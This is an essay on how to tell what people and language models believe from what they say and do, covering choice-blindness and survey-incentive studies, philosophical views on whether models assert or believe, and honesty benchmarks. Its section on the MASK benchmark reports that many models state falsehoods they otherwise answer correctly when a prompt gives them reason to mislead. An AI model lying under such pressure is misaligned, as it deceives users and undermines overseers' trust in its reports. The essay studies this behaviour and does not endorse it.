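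Part of the disagreement over Juliet is about how best to use the word "belief". Schwitzgebel says his argument is pragmatic. He thinks that if sincerely affirming equality were enough for believing in it, people would too easily regard themselves as free of prejudice. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he again argues for an account that draws attention to people's overall ways of acting and reacting. This may be a good reason to use the word as he does, but it gives a listener no new evidence about Juliet. Her students need to know how she will grade them, and her past grades are better evidence of that than her statements or Schwitzgebel's definition.

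### When people are wrong about their own choices

Experiments on how people explain their choices seem to support the more modest claim that reports are often mistaken. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

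In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) question whether the shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did. They may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. Position would then have affected their choices only by determining the order in which they compared the stockings. Either way, the study gives no reason to doubt what the shoppers said about their beliefs. A woman who said that the last pair was the best was wrong about the stockings, and perhaps about why she chose them, but she may well have believed what she said.

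Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. The participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

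Like the stocking study, this experiment mainly concerns the reasons for choices. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg came closer to testing beliefs. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of them. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and they often argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

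This shows that someone can argue sincerely for a view she rejected a few minutes earlier. But it does not show that her original answer was wrong. If she sees her own mark beside a statement, she has good reason to think she agreed with it, and she may trust the page more than her memory. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, they noticed 80% of the swaps. People may therefore know more about their choices than they can say when suddenly asked for a reason.

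### Ericsson and Simon's defence of verbal reports

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) held that people can accurately report information while they are attending to it, or very soon afterwards, as long as they are asked only for that information. For example, someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud may say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two", and she is voicing thoughts that she already has in words. If asked why she chose that method, she may have to work out an answer, and she can get it wrong.

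The stocking study did not meet these conditions, because the researchers asked shoppers what caused their choices. A single shopper could not have observed the effect of position by examining her own thoughts. The researchers found it by comparing the choices of many shoppers.

Later work supports part of the defence. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies that compared people who thought aloud during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud tended to slow people down but had almost no effect on how well they did. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than those who stayed silent, which suggests that doing so changed how they thought. These results show that people can voice their thoughts without disturbing them much, but not that their reports are complete or honest.

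Ericsson and Simon's conditions also help explain why some reports of belief are more trustworthy than others. A woman who says "The gun is loaded" as she puts it on the table is voicing a thought she has at that moment. So is Juliet when she says the races are equal, and her statement is good evidence of that thought. But she cannot learn from her present thoughts how she will react to her students throughout the term.

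### Paying people for correct answers

People also say things they do not believe because they have some other purpose. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may be using the question to praise their own party.

John Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, tried to separate these explanations by offering some respondents small payments for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently, many people who would otherwise have given their party's answer were aware that they didn't know the correct one.

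Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found a similar effect in questions about the economy. Payment significantly reduced partisan differences, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer accurately. They concluded that ordinary surveys record a mixture of what partisans know and what they would like to be true.

The payments work much like the bets Ramsey used to measure belief, and they require similar assumptions. A respondent must care more about the money than about supporting her party, and must expect the researchers to pay for the answer she thinks is true. If she thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures, she may give the official figure anyway to earn a dollar. Her answer then shows what she expects the researchers to count as correct. The on-screen message is useful because it reduced the gap without giving anyone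 a financial reason to guess what the researchers wanted. But both the money and the message may have made people think harder, in which case some of them formed a new belief instead of revealing an old one.

Paid "don't know" answers also need interpreting. Suppose a correct answer pays a dollar and "don't know" pays 25 cents. A respondent who is 40% confident in her best answer would earn 40 cents on average by giving it, so she should give it if she only wants to earn as much as possible. A respondent who says "don't know" may be less than 25% confident in her best answer, or she may prefer a certain 25 cents to a gamble.

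Researchers can sometimes recognise an insincere answer without paying anyone. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which picture showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. It is hard to believe that so many Trump voters misjudged the pictures. But Adam Berinsky (2018) found little sign of insincerity among people who endorsed political rumours, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim, which suggests that people sometimes mean the surprising things they tell pollsters.

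The paid answers in these experiments were still statements, so the experiments did not compare words with conduct. Payment gave respondents a financial reason not to give answers they thought were false. The results therefore suggest that conduct is often better evidence than speech because acting on something false usually does a person more harm than saying it.

### When conduct is the better evidence

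The symmetry argument also applies to conduct that conflicts with speech. The sister may avoid the footbridge because she dislikes heights or enjoys the longer walk, and her brother can conclude that she is wrong about her own belief only if he rules out such explanations. Juliet's conduct is more convincing because her comments, grades and hiring decisions all suggest the same belief, and it is hard to think of a separate desire that would explain each one.

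Crossing a bridge can be stronger evidence that someone believes it is safe than saying so, because crossing is dangerous if the bridge is unsafe. Suppose that 200 people work for a company that charges a toll to cross a bridge, and that half of them believe the bridge is safe. All 100 believers tell visitors that it is safe, and so do 60 of the others, who want to keep their jobs. An employee's statement then raises the probability that she believes it from 0.5 to 100/160, or about 0.63. On a given day, 40 of the believers cross the bridge, but only 2 of the others do, because they have an emergency. Seeing an employee cross therefore raises the probability that she believes the bridge is safe to 40/42, or about 0.95.

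An employee who does not cross gives the visitor much weaker evidence. Sixty believers and 98 others stay off the bridge that day, so the probability that such an employee believes it is safe falls only to 60/158, or about 0.38. Most of the believers had no reason to go to the other side. The sister's detour is stronger evidence, because she has to cross the ravine every morning and the bridge would save her a mile.

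Speech can also be risky. In this example, everyone who believes the bridge is safe says that it is. If an employee warns a visitor that it is dangerous, he can therefore be certain that she does not believe it is safe. She might lose her job for warning him, and he learns more from the warning than he would from watching her cross. Some actions, meanwhile, involve little risk. A politician who drives across the bridge for the cameras, after engineers have spent a week reinforcing it, gives little evidence of what he thought about it before.

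Actions are therefore usually better evidence than words when a person has a motive to misreport her belief, when acting on a false belief would harm her, and when few other desires would lead her to act in the same way. They are also better evidence of long-standing habits of judgement like Juliet's, which she can't observe by thinking about what she believes. If the sister has no reason to lie and her brother has seen her take the longer path only once, he would do better to ask her why.

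## Whether a language model's statements can be sincere

Suppose the man sends a photograph of the revolver to a language model, and the assistant replies, "The gun is loaded." If the woman had typed this, he could work out what she believed if he knew that she held the sentence true and what she meant by it. With the model, he has to ask whether it has any attitude toward the sentence or means anything by it, a question he never had to ask about her.

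If there is no belief behind a language model's reply, the reply is neither sincere nor insincere. Similarly, a recorded announcement that a train is approaching can be false, but it isn't a lie. Passengers can still learn about trains from the recording, as a user may learn about a subject from the model's reply, without learning what anyone believes.

### Whether models assert anything

The reply about the gun looks like an assertion, and the man will probably treat it as one. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models cannot perform speech acts, at least for now, and he connected this to whether they are agents.

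In outline, the case is that someone who asserts something does so for a purpose, could have kept quiet, and has to answer for it if it is false. A description of how a model produces tokens includes no wish to inform the man about his gun. If asserting also means giving one's word, as Moran thinks telling does, the model seems even less able to do it. If the man gets hurt, he may blame the company that runs the assistant, but he can hardly hold the network to a promise.

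A purely mechanical description of a language model does not show that the model lacks purposes, because a description of a person's speech that mentioned only nerve cells would leave out that person's purposes too. A model trained as an assistant behaves in many ways as though it aimed to inform. Whether that counts as having a purpose depends on what agency requires, which philosophers dispute.

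Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2026) take an intermediate position and place chatbots at "the edge of assertion", where young children may also belong. A two-year-old who says "ball under bed" probably does not understand that speakers vouch for what they say, and no one would hold her responsible if she were wrong. Her parents still rely on what she says when they look for the ball.

A child's parents learn what she believes from what she says, whether or not she has fully asserted it, but a liar asserts something without believing it. So even if philosophers agreed about whether language models assert, someone reading a model's reply would still not know whether it expressed a belief.

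### Shanahan's caution about "believes"

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has warned against applying the word "believes" to language models without considering how they work. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob understands that Alice wants to know, and he could look at a map, ask someone else or change his mind. The network inside the chatbot only predicts which words are likely to follow others. It may give a high probability to "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", but that isn't knowledge of any fact about the world.

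Shanahan distinguishes the network from the system that developers build around it. He thinks it is a mistake to say the network alone believes anything, because it cannot check its words against anything outside them. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. In his view a simple chatbot does not, but the word "belief" fits better when a system can use tools, process images or control a robot. Many current assistants can do the first two, so they come closer to his standard than Alice's chatbot does. For example, if the man sends a second photograph that shows empty chambers, the assistant may withdraw its reply.

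Shanahan's argument about the network alone is less secure. Predicting text about guns accurately might require internal states that track facts about guns, and he allows that training could produce whatever mechanisms make the predictions most accurate. He replies that these mechanisms would still respond to which words are likely, not to what is true. That distinction is clear for nursery rhymes but less clear for a long calculation, where the most likely next line in a careful textbook is usually the correct one.

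### Whose belief a statement would express

Shanahan also describes conversation with a chatbot as role play. Developers typically put a description of a helpful assistant at the start of the text, and the network continues it with what such a character would plausibly say. *Simulacra as conscious exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) describes the network as playing a distribution of characters rather than a single fixed one. Many characters fit the start of a conversation, and the words the program selects rule some of them out. If the man submits the same photograph twice, he may get one character who is sure the gun is loaded and another who says nobody could tell from a picture.

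An audience can't learn what an actor believes from his lines. If a language model's neural network is also playing a part, a reader has to ask whether its reply expresses a belief of the network, of the assistant character, or of nobody.

Treating the network as the speaker has the advantage that the network lasts longest, since the same weights produce every conversation. But the network also produces dialogue for fictional characters, such as a gangster who insists that the gun is empty. An observer would therefore have to know which part the network was playing before using a statement as evidence of the network's own beliefs, if it has any. This is similar to having to work out a human speaker's purpose.

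The character is easier to connect with the statement but harder to locate. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses the person-like things that models simulate and that at least seem to have stable dispositions. Jonathan Birch (2025) holds that these characters exist only as projections in the user's mind, because several models may help to produce one conversation and so no single thing with a mind lasts through it. Keeling and Street argue against this view. Birch's reason is strong if a believer has to be a particular machine or program, but weaker if having beliefs consists in behaving in an interpretable way, since several machines can produce one consistent pattern of behaviour.

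The belief might also belong to nobody. Readers say that Sherlock Holmes believes Moriarty is behind a crime without supposing that anyone really believes this. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains chatbots in terms of make-believe and connects this account with how people learn from scientific instruments. People can learn the temperature from a thermometer although it believes nothing. On such a view, the man could reasonably become more confident that the gun is loaded after reading the reply, but the reply would not be evidence of anyone's belief.

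Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use "roleplay" in different and possibly contradictory ways, particularly when discussing deception by models. They say the word appeals because it lets someone deny that a model has beliefs while still using the language of belief to explain its output. But real actors have beliefs of their own, for example that they are on stage and that the next line is theirs. If a network role-plays as actors do, it has beliefs too, though they may differ from the character's. If nothing with beliefs is playing the character, the comparison with acting explains much less.

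The comparison to an actor is also weaker when an assistant can use tools, because an actor who plays a surgeon only pretends to operate, while an assistant that issues a command to delete a file really deletes it.

### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for discussing what models do without first deciding whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that a gun is loaded, for example, if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes the gun is loaded. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is stipulating the meaning of a new term, not making a claim about belief, so someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness can use it too. The term leaves open whether models have real beliefs, and anyone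 who says that a model has "only" quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument that it lacks real ones.

Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which behaves as though it believed the flat has a certain shape and wanted to cover it. Congdon thinks the term therefore postpones the important question of how a quasi-belief differs from a belief.

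Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs are unstable, because they invert instantly when a user tells the model to act as a villain. He thinks something a single prompt can reverse is a prediction fitted to its context, not a psychological state.

Chalmers considers an objection of this kind and replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. Where a model's behaviour is inconsistent, it may have no quasi-beliefs, but he thinks current models are consistent enough to have many. He also attributes quasi-beliefs to a particular conversation, or "thread", rather than to the network. A thread is a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far, whichever machine carries it out. An instruction to act as a villain therefore affects only the thread in which it is given.

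This reply seems right about many plain matters of fact. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant for the capital of Australia in 100 conversations, wording the question differently each time, and it answers "Canberra" in 98. When she asks whether a certain poem is good, it praises the poem whenever she claims to have written it and criticises it whenever she says a rival did. Its behaviour supports attributing to it a quasi-belief about the capital but none about the quality of the poem.

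Playing a villain does not always reverse a quasi-belief either. A villain may tell the police that Australia's capital is Sydney, then send his accomplices to Canberra to rob the national mint. An interpreter can explain both actions by supposing that he believes the capital is Canberra and wants to deceive the police. The prompt has changed the character's purpose rather than the quasi-belief. If he sent his accomplices to Sydney instead, Congdon's objection would be much stronger.

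One could call a reply sincere, in an extended sense, if it matches one of the thread's quasi-beliefs. But an interpreter who looked only at the model's statements would find nearly all of them sincere, because she would use each statement both to attribute the quasi-belief and to confirm it. Sincerity would then be trivial, which is one side of the dilemma described earlier. To test whether a statement is sincere, she has to compare it with the assistant's other output. If the assistant says that the gun is loaded and then advises the man to pull the trigger to test the spring, she has reason to doubt that it quasi-believes what it said.

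### Whether typed words show what a machine means

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Donald Davidson's "Turing's Test" (1990) argues that typed words alone do not show what a machine means by them.

His account of interpretation suggests why. The visitor to Hungary learned what "Esik" meant because she could see when it was raining. If the shopkeeper had only sent her typed messages, she might have noticed which sentences tended to occur together, but she would have had no way to tell that any of them was about rain. Turing's judge doesn't notice this difficulty because he already reads English. He gives the machine's words their usual meanings, but that doesn't show that the machine means the same by them. Putnam's two women, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, could send the judge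 identical messages about different liquids.

Davidson imagines that lightning destroys him and turns a dead tree into his physical replica, Swampman. Nobody can tell the two apart, but Davidson holds that Swampman at first has no thoughts and means nothing by its sounds. If he is right, something can produce excellent philosophical prose without meaning anything by it, and reading more of its prose would not reveal this.

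In a footnote to the story, Davidson says he is not suggesting that an object created artificially or by accident could not think. Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a history of dealings with the world, after which it would make sense to say that he was thinking or speaking of things in it. By the same standard, whether a language model can mean anything depends on its history, not on whether people built it.

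Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts on his first day. If his friends assumed he believed the keys were in the drawer, they would predict his behavior just as well that day as a year later. A philosopher who thinks beliefs depend only on how something behaves and would behave has little reason to treat the two days differently.

### Borrowing reference from human speakers

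Even if Davidson is right about Swampman, language models differ from Swampman, whose sounds match Davidson's by coincidence. A model uses "house" as it does because people who lived in houses wrote about them and developers trained the model on that writing. Mallory asks why such training would not connect a chatbot to the causal chains that link human words to things.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models' words can refer to things through the human community that used those words. Kripke's point about the name "Cicero" helps show how this might work. A schoolboy who knows very little about Cicero can still refer to him, because he got the name from people who got it from others, and so on back to people who knew Cicero. If that connection is enough for the schoolboy, it is not obvious why a model would need to see Cicero to refer to him, or see a house to refer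 to one.

But the schoolboy has more than the chain of earlier uses behind the name. He uses many other words for things he has seen and touched, and when he learns the name "Cicero" he intends to refer to the same person as his teacher. A parrot that repeated the name after the same teacher would probably not refer to anyone. It is hard to say whether anything in a network corresponds to the schoolboy's intention.

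Davidson would not have been satisfied with the chain either, since he did not think communication depends on speaking as others do. On his view, words get their content through triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other. An assistant that exchanges only text with its users does not do this in any straightforward sense. The assistant with the photograph comes a little closer, because although it cannot pick up the revolver as the man can, both are responding to the same object.

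*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) considers a problem for the idea that a model only passes on what human authors meant. A library's books refer to things because their authors did. Suppose the man sends photographs of two revolvers, and the assistant names them Castor and Pollux and uses the names consistently for the rest of the conversation. No author gave these guns these names, so if "Castor" refers to one of them, the reference must come from somewhere else.

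The paper argues that, if interpretationism is true, such novel reference is direct evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It does not try to prove interpretationism, but argues that anyone who thinks it may be true, and accepts the argument about novel reference, should become somewhat more confident that models have these attitudes. An opponent can reply that the man gives "Castor" its reference when he reads the message and adopts the name. The paper acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what it takes for people to give something a new name, so there is no agreed standard for testing whether the assistant has done so.

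For most practical purposes, the man does not need to settle this. He knows what "The gun is loaded" means in English, and he can see which gun is in the photograph. But a sentence can have a clear meaning even if whoever produces it does not believe it, as with the physics student who repeats her textbook. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference, that would not settle whether anything about the assistant amounts to believing that the gun is loaded.

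### What models do with Moore's paradox

A speaker who understands assertion should find something wrong with "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models respond to such sentences the way people do. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and made three sentences from each by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences and asked whether what she said made sense.

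Eleven of the models came from three families whose developers publish the adjusted values, and the twelfth was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers ran each model with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model generates text working through the question before it answers. Overall, the models accepted the ordinary sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often, and the contradiction least often. People gave the same ranking in an earlier study.

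The models might simply have learned from their training text that people object to sentences of this form. To check, the researchers reworded the sentences and inserted other material into them. In every family, the models accepted the new versions no more often than the originals. The researchers then kept the wording and changed the situation to the classroom worksheet exercise, where Moore's sentence should make sense.

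They also included two controls. One was the ordinary sentence, to check whether the classroom made any remark seem more acceptable. The other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which should sound as odd as before because Robin is not reading "It's my turn" from the worksheet. The table shows how the models' average acceptance of each sentence changed in the classroom, in percentage points.

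| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, with the first half read aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moore's sentence, with nothing read aloud | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models therefore distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out. This is good evidence that they can apply the rule that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, at least to a case described to them. They may have learned the rule from philosophy, since Moore's name came up in the reasoning of the Qwen models and Haiku more than 89% of the time.

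### Models as speakers and as listeners

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models' judgements came from reasoning about what a speaker in Robin's position would say. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and what she was doing. To test how each model represented a speaker, they had it rate how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each situation. To test how it represented a listener, they separately gave it Robin's words and had it rate how likely each situation was.

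The two sets of ratings should agree. If Robin would never say something in a certain situation, a listener who hears her say it should rule that situation out.

In one situation, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe it is not. The researchers compare her to a visitor who has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still expects it to give way. In nearly all the models' ratings, she could say that it is not safe, matching her belief rather than her evidence. In most, she would not say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it," as the belief norm of assertion requires. But when the same models received that sentence as listeners, many rated Robin's situation as a likely source of it.

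Such mismatches were more common when the models used reasoning. The share of situations that a model ruled out as a speaker but allowed as a listener ranged from 2% to 34% without reasoning, depending on the family, and from 27% to 58% with it. Only three of the 12 models matched perfectly across the two roles without reasoning, and only one did with it.

The researchers also examined 1,741 samples of the models' reasoning. In 70% of the samples where the models had no information about Robin's situation, they invoked a rule about assertion or named the paradox, and then rejected the sentence. They never worked out what she could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Larger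 models might also do better, since most of those tested were fairly small.

The mismatch is weaker evidence against understanding than it may seem. People often apply a rule correctly without deriving it from a consistent picture of the speaker, and someone who finds Moore's sentence absurd might also rate 12 imaginary situations inconsistently. The researchers did not ask people for the speaker and listener ratings, so it is unknown how large the human mismatch would be.

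More importantly, every question in the study was about Robin, including the "speaker" ratings, which were predictions about what she would say. A skilled liar could answer these questions well, and a model could answer them all perfectly and still make statements of its own that match no belief.

Checking whether models avoid saying "p, but I don't believe p" would not help much in judging whether their statements are sincere. A system that learned to write like careful people would avoid such sentences because careful people do. Its statements would be consistent with each other whether or not it had any beliefs for them to match.

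To find out whether a model asserts only what it believes, researchers need evidence of its beliefs other than the assertion they are testing. Honesty benchmarks are designed to provide this evidence by comparing what a model says when it has a reason to mislead with what it says when it has none. But both are statements, so the comparison works only if the researchers are right about when the model has no reason to mislead.

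## What a language model says compared with what it does

If the man doubts what the woman says about the revolver, he can watch how she handles it. With a language model, there seems to be nothing to watch besides what it says, because almost everything it does is text, including the commands it gives to software tools.

But people also act by writing. A woman who emails her bank to move £500 into a friend's account has done something, and her instruction is neither true nor false. Whether a piece of text counts as conduct depends on what it is used for. Researchers who compare what models say with what they do can draw on five kinds of output:

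- a direct answer, such as "The file is not needed";
- an answer to the same question in a different wording, or under pressure to say something else;
- a stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure that the file is not needed";
- a choice or a bet, such as picking a diagnosis for an imaginary patient;
- a command that changes something through a tool, such as deleting the file.

A language model's answers and stated confidences are reports of belief, or at least look like them. Its choices, bets and commands are not reports, and they show belief only together with assumptions about what the model is trying to achieve, just as a woman's umbrella shows that she expects rain only if we assume she wants to stay dry. Choices in experiments are a borderline case, because they usually have no consequences. A model that picks a diagnosis for an imaginary patient may be doing little more than saying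 which diagnosis is right, whereas a command to delete a real file has an effect whether or not anyone reads it.

### Answers under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers that models give with and without pressure to lie. Each of its 1,500 test examples concerns a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an official who wants the rate to sound lower. Other prompts are neutral questions about the same fact.

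The researchers ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief; otherwise they record that the model has no belief. They count a response under pressure as a lie when it contradicts the belief, and do not count evasive responses. They also avoid prompts that offer new evidence, since a model might then change its belief instead of lying.

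The study tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, and none of the models it reports on was plainly honest in more than 46%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation gave more accurate answers when asked neutrally but also tended to lie more, which a test that counted only correct answers would not have shown.

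The comparison shows that many of the model's false statements do not come from ignorance, because it gives the right answer without pressure. But Ren and colleagues identify the model's belief by asking it more questions. They say that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also use this belief when giving directions to the capital, but the benchmark does not test behavior of this kind. If training had taught a model to repeat a popular misconception whenever the subject came up, it might give the same false answer with and without pressure, and the benchmark would score it as honest but inaccurate.

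*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes a different group of examples, in which the model privately receives the relevant facts at the start, along with encouragement to tell the user something false. The benchmark includes no neutral questions for these examples, so the researchers don't rely on further answers, but they must assume that the model accepts what it has just read.

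Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement the speaker does not believe but intends someone else to accept. They built the intention into the situations and did not test for it separately. If the network is playing a press officer, as Shanahan's account of role play suggests, the two answers may come from two characters, and neither has to be lying.

To check their labels, the researchers asked GPT-4o a follow-up question, designed to take it out of its role, about whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as clearly honest or clearly dishonest. This makes it less likely that the labels are arbitrary, but the check, too, relies on the model's answer to a question.

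### What a stated confidence measures

Researchers often say how confident a model is, not just whether it believes something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean this literally, rather than using "the model is 75% confident" as shorthand for "we can get a useful figure of 75% out of the model". Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, and they worry that a model might merely imitate a person whose confidence is well judged. They would have no reason to worry about this if they only wanted useful figures.

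If the claims are literal, they can be false. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A model that finds its way around a simulated building using text commands might have degrees of confidence about where the walls are, or it might just have learned patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Even if models do have degrees of confidence, the usual ways of measuring them may not work.

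The simplest way to find out how confident a language model is in a claim is to ask it. Because a program selects tokens partly at random, the answer may be 95% on one occasion and 80% on the next, so Keeling and Street conclude that no single answer directly shows the model's confidence. This variation alone is not a serious problem, since a bathroom scale whose readings vary by a kilogram still gives evidence of weight, particularly if someone averages several readings. But we lack a reason to think that the model's answers, averaged or not, depend on its confidence.

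Another method is to ask the factual question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 conversations out of 100, researchers infer that it is about 95% confident that he was. But the count depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a high temperature evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.9, and at 2 it falls to about 0.63. The user can also exclude unlikely tokens, in which case the model might answer "Yes" every time. A change in these settings is no reason to think that the model has become surer of the answer.

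Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature that developers used in training, usually 1, and leaving every token available. This removes the distortion but does not explain why a model's confidence should show up as variation in its answers, since a person who is 75% sure that Fincher directed the film does not say "no" a quarter of the time.

Researchers can also skip the counting and read the probabilities directly. But probabilities of this kind belong to tokens, and confidence is confidence that something is so, which means that someone has to say how to get from one to the other. Suppose that, when asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model gives these probabilities to the next token:

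| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways of saying yes, such as "sure" | 0.10 |
| "No" and other ways of saying no | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.08 |

Counting only "Yes" gives the model a confidence of 0.50, and counting every way of saying yes gives 0.60. Leaving out the irrelevant words and "probably", then rescaling the rest, gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last is the most reasonable, but it ignores "probably", which expresses an attitude to the question just as "yes" does. There is also no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Asking "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may also produce different probabilities, although the question is the same.

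These objections concern confidence as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Economists often follow Ramsey in using a different notion, in which a person's degrees of confidence are whatever numbers make sense of her choices. Keeling and Street point out that researchers using this notion would need evidence of consistent choices, which none of the three methods provides.

### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

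More recent experiments do collect choices. They cannot simply copy Ramsey, who could assume that the woman wanted the wine, because nobody knows what a language model wants or whether a promised reward makes any difference to it. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, one speaker is told that models cannot respond to incentives and admits that they may not react to a payment rule in a prompt.

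Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, designed tests that do not require the researcher to know the model's preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four sets of cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children, with 200 patients in each set and five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

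If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should add none. Suppose it gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. The disease should be equally common in both groups. If 18 of the 40 have it (45%) but only 12 of the 60 do (20%), the model's decisions contain information about the patients that its stated probabilities leave out.

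Yamin and colleagues found some information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and condition. They measured how much it improved a prediction of who was ill by adding the decision to the stated probability. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% or 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error around the reduction includes zero.

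They also tested whether a model's decisions change with the probabilities it states. As a model calls the disease more likely, it should shift towards decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The decisions clearly shifted as expected in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the evidence could not rule out that they stayed the same over part of the range, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the decisions failed the test.

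A model's decisions can therefore reveal something its reports omit, but the stronger models' reports contained most of what their decisions revealed. This gives limited support to the idea that conduct is the better evidence. The decisions were also only words about imaginary patients, and part of the procedure involved asking the model what it would decide if it had to, which is close to asking for another report.

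Yamin and colleagues' tests still rely on an assumption about desire, namely that what a model values depends only on its decision and on whether the patient is ill. A model might prefer to diagnose heart disease in older patients without having any view about whether they have it. Older patients are ill more often, so its decisions would help to predict illness, and it would seem to know more than it said. The researchers recognise that no test of behaviour could distinguish this preference from a belief, and they choose to count it as belief. Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent who believes what it reports, and a sufficiently skilled deceiver could behave like that too.

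The models' probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients exercise, and gives a 10% chance of diabetes to those who exercise and 40% to the rest, it should give a 25% chance to a patient from this group when it is not told whether he exercises. All the models typically missed such figures by more than an ordinary statistical program trained on the true rates did. Models that did well when the researchers compared their reports with their decisions did not necessarily do well on this test. People's probabilities are often inconsistent too, so this is weak evidence that models have no beliefs, but it makes it harder to say exactly how confident the models are.

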